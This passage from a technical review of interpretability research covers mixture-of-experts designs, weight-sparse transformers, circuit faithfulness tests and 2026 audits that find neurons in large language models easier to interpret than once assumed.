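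The second bracket sums the hidden vectors of all the chosen input halves before any output half receives them. Features from different input halves can therefore interfere, and the Gram matrix does not have 262,144 separate blocks.

Park and colleagues trained Monet models with 850 million, 1.4 billion and 4.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, alongside ordinary LLaMA-style models that were 7% to 10% smaller. The second version of Monet did better than the first, but its average over eight benchmarks was still 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points below that of the ordinary models without worked examples in the prompt, and 0.7 to 1.7 points below with five. Monet also computes all the halves and multiplies the unselected ones by zero, so it loses much of the usual saving in computation.

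The evidence that its experts are monosemantic consists of examples and removal tests. One expert responds to US states, and separate experts respond to "Bay" in "Bay Area" and in "Bayesian". For the removal tests, the researchers assigned an expert to a subject if the expert's routing probability was at least twice as high for that subject as for any other. Removing a subject's experts lowered accuracy on that subject by an average of 2.7 points across 14 subjects, while accuracy on other subjects mostly changed little. Accuracy had little room to fall, since the 1.4-billion-parameter versions scored about 35% on a test where guessing gives 25%.

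Results for a version trained on code were clearer. Removing the Python experts cut the score on Python problems by 30.6 points and the scores on five other languages by an average of 1.1 points. In another test, removing the 4.1% of experts most associated with toxic text lowered the probability of toxic continuations to toxic prompts from 0.93 to 0.77, without lowering scores on the benchmarks.

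Removal tests are useful for control but provide little evidence about interference, because an expert that mixed a dozen unrelated Python features would pass them as easily as an expert with only one.

### MoE-X: experts with few active neurons

Each expert is a small dense MLP, so its neurons can still be polysemantic. After their chess experiments with wide MLPs, Yang and colleagues proposed MoE-X, which is designed to make activations sparse inside each expert as well. It replaces GELU with ReLU, which reduced the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166 with two experts running.

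It also changes the router to favour experts in which few neurons will fire. Running every expert to find out would defeat the purpose, so the router estimates the number. It treats the weights that each input coordinate sends to an expert's neurons as draws from a normal distribution. The neurons' inputs then also follow a normal distribution, with a mean $\mu_e$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$ that are cheap to compute, and the expected share of active neurons is

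$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_e}{\sigma_e}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The estimate is accurate, with a correlation stronger than −0.95 between an expert's routing score and its number of active neurons. It's less obvious that the quietest expert is the right one, because an expert that knows nothing about chess might also be quiet on a chess game. Training has to arrange the experts so that low activity coincides with usefulness.

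The table gives results on chess games. Coverage is the single-neuron score from the earlier chess experiments, and reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the board. The models use the same number of active parameters. Switch, a standard expert design, and MoE-X both run two out of eight experts.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 | 0.213 |
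| Dense, SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 | 0.216 |
| Monet, first version | 0.312 | 0.528 | 0.210 |
| Monet, second version | 0.283 | 0.482 | 0.212 |
| Switch | 0.424 | 0.734 | 0.212 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 | 0.211 |

Both versions of Monet scored below the ordinary dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet's experts can't work independently because they share halves, which fits the formula above. Nearly all the improvement in coverage came from using ordinary experts. MoE-X added almost nothing to coverage but improved reconstruction, mostly through ReLU, which alone raised it from 0.734 to 0.829.

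The eight experts also gave Switch and MoE-X four times as many neurons in total as the dense model. In the same paper's earlier experiments, a dense layer with 8,192 neurons had a coverage of 0.53, higher than that of any model in the table. Unless the settings differed in some important way, width may matter more than routing.

On ordinary text, the small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 18.4 for Switch and 22.8 for a GPT-2 model with fewer active parameters. The medium version reached 14.8, slightly better than Switch at 15.4, and results on three other text collections were mixed. MoE-X therefore predicts text about as well as an ordinary expert model. The small version's neurons were about as easy to describe as the features of a sparse autoencoder, and the medium version's were easier, but both comparisons used an autoencoder from a small GPT-2.

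### Neurons in ordinary expert models

If experts separated features without any special design, as developers hope, the benefit would appear in ordinary expert models. Korznikov and colleagues state that the active units of such models remain polysemantic, citing *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025). That paper instead argues that the loss term developers usually add to spread tokens evenly over the experts makes the experts too similar. Similar experts do not imply polysemantic neurons, since two experts could contain the same monosemantic neurons.

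Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, trained simple classifiers on 12 models to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or elements of computer code, from between 1 and 64 neurons of an expert or a dense MLP. If one neuron is enough to detect a concept, the model has not spread that concept over many neurons. Single neurons in experts often detected concepts almost perfectly, while those in dense models did much worse. The advantage grew as routing became sparser. It was smaller in Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, than in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%. OLMoE, which has seven billion parameters but only about one billion active, also beat a dense model with seven billion, so total size alone does not explain the result.

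However, the method favours expert models. Herbst and colleagues reported the best result from any expert in any layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts to choose from, while a dense model has only a few dozen MLP layers. They also tested each expert only on the tokens it received. Of 5,000 examples per concept, an average expert in that model would receive about 300 and use about 80 for testing. The best of thousands of scores on small samples tends to be high by chance, and sparser routing makes the samples smaller. This bias is in the same direction as the reported trend. A fair control would divide a dense model's neurons and tokens into random groups of the same sizes and again take the best score.

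A neuron that detects one concept well may also respond to concepts the test did not include. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that some superposition probably remains within experts, and perhaps between them.

Herbst and colleagues found that most experts, each taken as a whole, fit a short description, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Ye and colleagues, who looked at six models, called individual experts polysemantic. The findings differ partly because Herbst and colleagues based their descriptions on the 20 passages where an expert had its largest effect, and the strongest examples can look more consistent than the rest, as with SoLU.

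Ye and colleagues found clearer meanings in the sequence of experts that a token passes through. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon follows different paths in a Python type annotation, before a list and in a time of day. In gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer, tokens with the same top expert in each of nine successive layers tended to share a meaning, even across languages. There are about 35 trillion possible paths of that length, so a path should pick out a narrower group of tokens than a single expert does. Paths help describe what a model is doing with a token, but the neurons along a path also serve many other paths and may still mix features.

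Experts may mix features less than their varied uses suggest. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked neurons in six models by the size of their contribution on text from different domains, such as medicine, mathematics and code. The top 6.25% of neurons overlapped by 58% to 74% between two samples from the same domain and by 15% to 24% between domains. Individual experts served several domains, with partly different neurons for each. A domain is far broader than a feature, though, so a neuron that responds only to medical text could still respond to several unrelated features of that text.

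### Overlap outside the experts

Some recent models also have a shared expert that runs on every token. This expert works like a dense MLP, so routing doesn't separate its features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) estimated how much different neurons influenced the output of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has one shared expert and 128 routed experts in each layer. In most layers, the routed experts accounted for less than about half of the total influence. The method may underestimate their influence, but much of the model's computation may still bypass the routed experts. A manual inspection of a few examples from another mixture-of-experts model also suggested that features were combinations of several neurons within one expert.

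Experts that run on the same token still add their outputs to the residual stream, where the directions of those outputs can overlap. Guo and colleagues added a fine-tuning penalty for similar output directions among these experts and reported up to 45% less overlap between experts. Like the orthogonal updates of Oh and colleagues, the penalty acts on total outputs, not on individual features.

The router's input is the same residual stream, in which many features overlap. Ye and colleagues found that routers rely mainly on the coordinates with the largest values, and that the top 2% of coordinates alone predicted the highest-scoring expert 38% to 78% of the time. A rare feature with a weak signal may therefore have little effect on routing, and stronger features may determine which expert processes it.

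## Weight sparsity: fewer connections through which features can interfere

Because experts, neurons and attention heads all share one residual stream, each can influence any later component, even when that influence serves no purpose. Weight sparsity limits the connections between components by setting most of the network's weights to exactly zero. OpenAI researchers have used it to find circuits small enough to draw in full. However, their models take far more compute to train than a ParityTransformer, and a replication suggests that the circuits do not always match what the model does.

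### Interference weights

Suppose an early component writes to the residual stream along a direction $u$ and a later component reads along a direction $v$. The dot product $v \cdot u$ is the strength of the connection between them, which researchers call a virtual weight because the model doesn't store it as a separate number. In a model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, the direct connections from each input token to each possible next token form a table of 16.8 million virtual weights. These are all products of two matrices that contain 2.1 million numbers in total. Training can't set the virtual weights independently, so strengthening a useful connection also changes many others.

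In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) examined a one-layer transformer with these dimensions, trained on English text and code. They define interference weights as connections between interpretable components that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. To get interpretable components, they replaced the MLP neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a separate network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input using sparse features. Writing out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

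The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection raises the loss whenever it affects the output. It does little harm in practice because other paths through the model make "utions" very unlikely. The example is convincing partly because it involves only tokens, so it doesn't depend on how well the transcoder works.

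A large virtual weight can thus be unimportant, so Turner and colleagues used two other measures. Effectiveness estimates how far the output probabilities move when the weight is removed:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big].$$

Here *a* lists the weight's contributions to the logits (the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities), and the variance weights each token by its probability *p*. Adding 2 to the logit of a token with a one-in-a-million probability gives an effectiveness of 0.000002. Adding 0.5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 20% gives 0.02, ten thousand times as much. The other measure, helpfulness, is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so it is negative for a harmful weight.

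Virtual weights of every size included both helpful and harmful ones, but the most effective weights were nearly all helpful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The remaining 15% is about 50 million connections, many times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, 47.6% of virtual weights lowered the loss on average, but an estimated 2.4% of all weights would account for 90% of the total benefit. Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference is not enough to make this model readable, and that a better choice of components might allow much more pruning.

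Effectiveness is an average over ordinary text, so using it to prune could remove connections that matter only on rare inputs. Pruning virtual weights also changes only the description of the model. Deleting the link from "IN" to "utions" in the transformer itself would change other links, because they are computed from the same parameters.

### Training with most weights at zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models in which the weights themselves are sparse. Most of the models had eight layers and 2,048 residual channels (the coordinates of the residual stream), and were trained on Python code written by GPT-4 models. After every training step, the researchers kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually lowered the share of nonzero weights,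 usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The optimiser kept tracking gradients for all the weights, so a weight at zero could become nonzero again if its next update was large enough. The researchers also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in the network. They added one dense table that predicts the next token from the current token alone, so the sparse weights did not need to store common token pairs.

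Sparse weights also remove most virtual weights. If one neuron writes to four of the 2,048 channels and a later neuron reads from four, all chosen at random, the chance that they share a channel is about 0.8%. Otherwise, the direct connection between them is exactly zero, whereas practically every pair in a dense model has some connection. An ordinary transformer's architecture doesn't give the residual stream preferred axes, but the zeros in sparse matrices do, because rotating the stream would fill those matrices with nonzero numbers.

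In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls weight sparsity a straightforward way to be sure that a model has no interference weights. This claim depends on treating each neuron and residual channel as one feature. If two features share a channel, a component that reads the channel for one of them also receives the other.

### A circuit for closing strings

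To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, and looked for the smallest circuit that could still do each task. The parts of a circuit, called nodes, are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search gives each node a switch $m_i$, equal to 1 if the node stays and 0 if it goes, and trains the switches to minimise

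$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

while the model's weights stay fixed. Nodes outside the circuit stay at their average value on the training data, a method known as mean ablation. The researchers normally aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, which determines where it attends, and the second neuron's signal as its value, which determines what it copies. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark, copies its type and makes the matching mark more likely.

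The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges, including the nine in the circuit. With so few edges, a researcher might be able to find the circuit from the weights alone, without knowing the task. But only some of the circuit's nodes had a single meaning across all the training data.

Other circuits were harder to separate from the rest of the model. To decide how many brackets should close a list, one model averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. The main circuit has six channels with 283 edges, and parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. Even so, they used their explanation to predict that a long list would dilute the averaged signal and make the model close a nested list as if it were flat. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

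### Sixteen times fewer edges

At equal pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense ones, averaged over the tasks. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on its task. The sparse and dense models also tended to have high loss on the same tokens, and their losses on individual tokens were about as correlated as those of dense models trained from different random starts. This makes it less likely that the sparse models reached the same average loss by learning something quite different, though they could still lack a few rare features without this showing in the correlation.

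Among models of the same total size, those with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but predicted text less well. Making a model wider without adding nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better, because the same number of connections could be placed in more positions. For example, specifying the positions of one million nonzero weights takes about 4.7 million bits if there are ten million possible positions, and about 8.1 million bits if there are 100 million. The positions therefore hold more information in a wider model, while each neuron has fewer connections. Adler and Shavit's counting argument does not rule out such a network, which has many neurons and a short description.

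Longer training did not have the same benefit. It lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

The equal-loss comparison does not account for computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of this difference comes from hardware. An H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on its dense matrix units and about 60 trillion on its other units. The dense units cannot skip scattered zeros, so a program has to either multiply by the zeros or use the slower units.

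Training is also inefficient because the gradients and the optimiser's running averages remain dense, the early steps use nearly dense matrices, and many neurons die. Gao and colleagues expect better software to recover some of the lost efficiency, but they argue that scattered weights can never be as efficient as dense ones on any hardware. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities, and they propose building interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3 instead.

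Even that would require circuits to stay interpretable at a much larger scale. Gao and colleagues had trouble preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described both this problem and the amount of compute required as unsolved.

### Coupling a sparse model to a dense one

A sparse model could still be useful for explaining an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP module. The training loss penalises inaccurate translations. It also penalises differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids that begin in one model and finish in the other.

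The researchers then used the sparse model to edit a four-layer dense one. They took a prompt with a double-quoted string and changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark. They translated this change to the dense model through a bridge, which made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit that targeted whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

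These edits show that the bridges can find a useful direction in the dense model, but not that the dense model computes with that direction in the same way as the sparse model. Two models can represent the type of quotation mark similarly but compute it through different circuits.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compares circuits in dense and sparse models more directly, but without bridges. The researchers trained models with about 416 million parameters to predict steps of simple proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Groups of connections in the dense model's circuits overlapped little with those in a model with 75% of its weights at zero, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. The measured overlap in attention heads was high, but it fell sharply when they broke ties between equally ranked heads at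 random. Low overlap is weak evidence that the models use different algorithms, because separately trained models can perform the same function with different heads.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A circuit is faithful if it works the same way as the full model. Good performance on a task doesn't guarantee this, because pruning could build a solution out of parts that the model uses for something else. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested for this problem in two-layer models trained on simple stories.

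Drori first reproduced most of the main result. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks that required choosing a pronoun. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. Drori then checked whether the circuits matched the models and found four kinds of failure.

Pruning could produce a circuit even for a nonsensical task. Drori's task was to predict "is" after a sentence about a boy and "when" after one about a girl, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned such a rule. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", took about ten nodes. The number of nodes therefore reflects something about the model, but finding a small circuit is not enough to show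 that the model uses it.

Another circuit left out an important step. In the full model, an attention head finds the name in the sentence and copies its gender. Pruning removed the parts that direct attention, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the remaining value channels were active almost only on names.

Some nodes also changed meaning after pruning. One was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned model.

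The clearest failure involved prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". Drori pruned only on prompts where the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right 89% of the time on these prompts and 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it could not have been using the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used the second rule, since they gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both people had the same gender.

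Drori suspects that the final layer normalisation accounts for part of the problem. Suppose many nodes in the full model each contribute 0.5 towards the right answer, and the residual vector has a length of 10. After normalisation to length 1, each contribution is 0.05. If pruning removes most of the other activity and the length falls to 1, a single remaining node contributes 0.5, ten times as much. Holding the normalisation at the full model's values made the circuits much larger. It improved their behaviour on same-gender prompts in one model but worsened it in another.

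As Drori points out, these tests undermine the pruning method more than the training method. Drori also set the removed nodes to zero, whereas the original experiments set them to their average. Zeroing usually gave smaller circuits; averages might have given more faithful ones, but with around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun.

Gao and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, but they anticipated some of the criticism in their paper. They acknowledge that the circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing, in which replacing any supposedly irrelevant activation with its value on some other input, not just with its average, should leave the result unchanged. They also present evidence that Drori's tests do not address, especially their successful prediction about long lists, which they checked on the full model. This evidence makes the bracket circuit more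 credible than one that only has a low task loss.

The 16-fold figure is less secure because it depends entirely on the pruning method. Pruning might find unfaithful shortcuts more easily in sparse models than in dense ones, which would exaggerate the difference. One comment on Drori's post proposes a harder test, in which an adversary chooses which nodes outside the circuit to remove to try to make the loss as high as possible. Repeating the comparison with that test would show how much of the advantage remains.

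### Explaining single weights

Studying weights in the full model, on all kinds of text, also avoids the pruning problem. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one MLP weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote about 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each as a short Python function. For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' code model matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

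To test a rule *f*, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. If $L_0$ is the original loss, $L_{\varnothing}$ the loss without the weight and $L_f$ the loss with the weight present only where *f* holds, the rule recovers a share

$$R(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\varnothing} - L_0}$$

of the weight's effect. A good rule has a high $R(f)$, and its opposite has a low one. The weight passes if $R(f)$ is at least 0.75, $R(\text{not } f)$ is at most 0.25, and the rule applies to no more than half of all tokens. The strictest version of the test required a reliably high average score over ten new samples of text.

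| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on new text | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because both were trained on the same stories. The ranking of the four models stayed the same when different language models wrote the rules, although the percentages changed by up to 30 percentage points.

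Part of the gap may arise because a sparse model has fewer connections to do the same work, so removing one tends to have a larger effect, which is easier to measure and describe. The gap remained among weights with similarly large effects, but the dense models had few such weights, and the sample from Pythia had none.

Most nonzero weights failed the strictest test even in the best model. Some may have had a clear role that a short function couldn't express, such as responding only to references to people. The rules that passed usually depended on one to three neighbouring tokens, and they describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Still, these results are better evidence than circuit size that weight sparsity makes a model's parts easier to understand, because the tests cover ordinary text and leave the rest of the model in place.

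### Sparse factors for a finished model

Several groups have tried to get the benefits of sparse connections without training a sparse model from scratch. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a trained dense model and approximate each weight matrix *W* as a product of two sparse matrices:

$$W \approx AB.$$

Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a unit that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. The method fits *A* and *B*, under a fixed limit on their number of nonzero entries, to reproduce the layer's outputs on a sample of real activations.

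The researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small in this way, leaving 26.8 million nonzero weights. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries reduced the loss from 3.90 to 3.44. A model that they trained from scratch with Gao and colleagues' method and the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. The factorised version used 20.6 million tokens, less than 1% of the 2.9 billion used to train the model from scratch.

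That figure excludes the text used to train GPT-2 itself. It is a fair measure of the extra training text needed by someone who already has a dense model, but not of the total needed to get a sparse one. The factors were also only about 68% sparse relative to the original matrices, far below the 99.9% sparsity of Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

Circuits in the two models needed similar numbers of edges on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the supposed circuit from the model trained from scratch hardly hurt its performance, or even improved it, while removing the factorised model's circuits did hurt performance. The model trained from scratch may have been too weak at those tasks to have clear circuits.

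Yan, Huang and colleagues also replaced single matrices in larger models, including Qwen3.5-27B. At equal loss, their circuits needed fewer edges than circuits built from transcoder features. This comparison favours sparse factors because a transcoder feature normally reads from and writes to every coordinate, but their circuits generally needed fewer units too.

The method takes much less compute because it hardly changes what the model computes, but for the same reason it can't remove much interference. If *AB* is close to *W*, the connections between the components on either side of the matrix hardly change either. A harmful link like the one from "IN" to "utions" would remain, spread over several sparse units. The researchers warn against assuming that each unit is independent or has a single meaning.

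*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes a trained model's attention patterns sparse. The model then uses fewer attention heads and edges for individual tasks. Sparse attention limits which tokens exchange information, but it does not stop features from overlapping in the residual stream.

### Overlap between sparse directions

Gao and colleagues measured circuit size, which they describe as only a proxy for interpretability, and did not count features or measure the angles between them. They found that activations in the residual stream became more concentrated in a few channels as weights became sparser, which is consistent with a cleaner representation but doesn't establish one. Some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other work, though less than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition within small groups of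 nodes may be useful to the model, or that a few thousand channels may be too few to avoid it.

Sparse directions need not overlap less on average than dense ones. Suppose each feature writes to four of 2,048 channels, with equal strength and random signs. About 99.2% of pairs share no channel and are exactly orthogonal. Nearly all the others share one channel and overlap by 0.25 in one direction or the other. The mean squared overlap is therefore

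$$0.0078 \times 0.25^2 \approx \frac{1}{2{,}048},$$

the same as for dense random directions, where almost every pair overlaps a little, typically by about 0.022. The Welch bound limits both arrangements equally. Making the directions sparse has only moved the overlap into fewer, much stronger pairs.

That can still be an improvement. With 20 features active at equal strength, about 85% of the inactive ones would have no readout error, and most of the rest would be off by a quarter of an active feature's strength. With dense random directions, almost every inactive feature would be off by around a tenth. Circuits would be much easier to trace in the sparse version, because most features could not affect each other directly. A neuron with a negative bias might do better with the dense version, since the bias can suppress many small errors more easily than a few large ones. Training can also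 determine which features share a channel, and it would probably group those that are rarely active at the same time, as it did in the toy networks of 2022.

Turner and colleagues' measures would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train a sparse and a dense transformer to the same loss, compute the virtual weights of both, and compare how much loss the harmful ones cause. They would also need to check that the sparse model had not dropped the rarer features.

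## How much unrelated mixing large standard transformers contain

Nearly all of these designs are based on the assumption that an ordinary transformer packs unrelated features into the same neurons, so interpreting it requires either a different design or a second network to decode it. Much of the evidence for this assumption came from small or old models and from weak tools. In 2026, several research teams re-examined neurons in large modern models and found them far easier to interpret than the assumption implies.

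### Circuits built from ordinary neurons

Arora and colleagues tested whether circuits made of neurons have to be larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and the task of matching a verb to its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". The score *m* was the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. To judge a circuit *C*, they set everything outside it to its average value and computed

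$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where *M* is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node at its average. They then did the reverse, averaging out the circuit and keeping the rest. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first test and 0 on the second. The second test catches circuits that leave out backup neurons, such as the three-neuron circuit for "mirror" in the Sparse Transformer.

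Two changes of method made neurons look much better than in earlier work. Earlier comparisons had represented an MLP layer by its output, the vector it adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations before the output matrix mixes them, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also changed how they ranked neurons by importance. The usual method averages gradients at several points between two prompts, which is slow and can be noisy in deep models. They replaced it with RelP, which freezes parts of each nonlinear step at their values on the given prompt, so that the model becomes linear and a single gradient is enough. They used this linear model only for the ranking and ran the final tests on the original model.

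With both changes, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both tests. Sparse autoencoder features did no better. On a harder task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, the team found small sets of neurons for the intermediate step from city to state and could change the answer by steering them.

These results show that a single behaviour depends on few neurons. Each of those neurons may still have more than one meaning, as in any small circuit.

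### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, a Google image classifier from 2014. It fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others made it a standard example of unrelated mixing. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejects that reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, and thinks the neuron detects a V shape. It also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face. The V-shape account is better than "cats or cars" because it also covers things that are neither cats nor cars.

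The same 2020 paper described a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. The researchers thought the network was storing the car feature where later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

The retraining experiments are more directly relevant to design. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger versions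 had a neuron for each kind.

This differs from what the toy networks would lead us to expect, which is that a shortage of neurons pushes unrelated features together. Most of the toy networks had independent features, with no broader concept covering several of them, so the network could only overlap features or drop them. A network trained on real images can also merge related things into one category. An image classifier may be able to do this more often than a language model, which has to keep track of many names and facts that can't be usefully merged.

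### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training, each of which can lead to others. In one language model, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Superposition would instead combine features because they rarely occur together, whether or not they are related.

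Some apparent mixtures also turn out to have a single meaning. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, which quotes the essay at length, describes a neuron in a frontier model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses. The decoded addresses contained words with "pr" in them.

The weakness of this explanation is that a long enough chain can connect almost anything. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic discussion of the essay, invents a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, then explains that Italy makes or grows them all. The example is meant to show that seemingly unrelated items can follow a hidden rule, but it shows equally well how easily a clever reader can invent one. One could measure this by mixing the examples that most strongly activate two randomly chosen neurons and counting how often interpreters still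 report a single meaning.

A better way to separate the two explanations would be to train the same model from several random initializations. The combinations of features in neurons should differ from run to run if they are arbitrary, while similar combinations should recur if new meanings develop from old ones.

### What the audits counted

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. About 90% of "neuron poles" had one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% had two related functions, and the remaining 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

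A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's range. Neurons in models like Qwen and Llama have a gate, and their activation is

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x),$$

where *x* is the layer's input, *g* and *u* are two learned directions, and SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. When the gate is open, the second factor decides the sign of *a*. The neuron then adds *a* times a fixed vector *w* to the residual stream, so it can push along *w* or in the opposite direction.

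Counting poles separately makes sense because a neuron can't be positive and negative on the same token, but it can hide polysemanticity. A neuron that responded to French text at one end and to chess at the other would count as two clean poles, although it is polysemantic by the usual definition. A model could therefore store two unrelated features in every neuron, as an antipodal pair, and still get a perfect score. Even if such neurons counted as clean, a score of 90% clean poles would mean that only 81% of neurons are clean at both ends, assuming the two ends are independent.

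The percentages also depend on whether the auditor includes weak activations. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the auditing tool missed because it processed only the preceding text. When Cammarata looked only at strong activations in smaller samples, he estimated that about 97% of poles had no arbitrary mixing. He warns against treating any such score as precise.

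A second audit re-examined GPT-2 XL, which Cammarata's former project at OpenAI had studied in 2023. The model's weights have not changed since, so the two results differ only because researchers measured it differently.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons examined | All 307,200 | Random sample of 500 |
| Standard | A short explanation by GPT-4 captures over half the variance in the neuron's activations | The neuron has one main meaning |
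| Share that passed | 1.7% | About 70% |

Neurons counted towards the 2023 figure, which the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives as 5,203, only if their explanations predicted their activations accurately. An explanation whose predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the real activations would capture 49% of the variance and just fail. A neuron with one clear meaning could also fail because GPT-4 described it badly. The 2026 figure, which Hindustan Times reports, rests on a looser judgement made with much better tools. Its sampling error, with a sample of 500, is only about four percentage points either way. The comparison shows that the old figure greatly understated how readable the neurons were, but it doesn't show that readability rose fortyfold. Comparing 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen3-32B is worse still, because the model and the unit counted also differ.

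### Removing the weak activations

Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more rigorous tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each pass through the model raised the loss by only 2.9%. SoLU needed a test like this. This model's performance depends mostly on the strong, readable activations, although 2.9% is not negligible. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, it would be about 0.06 nats, several times the usual gap between SoLU models and ordinary ones.

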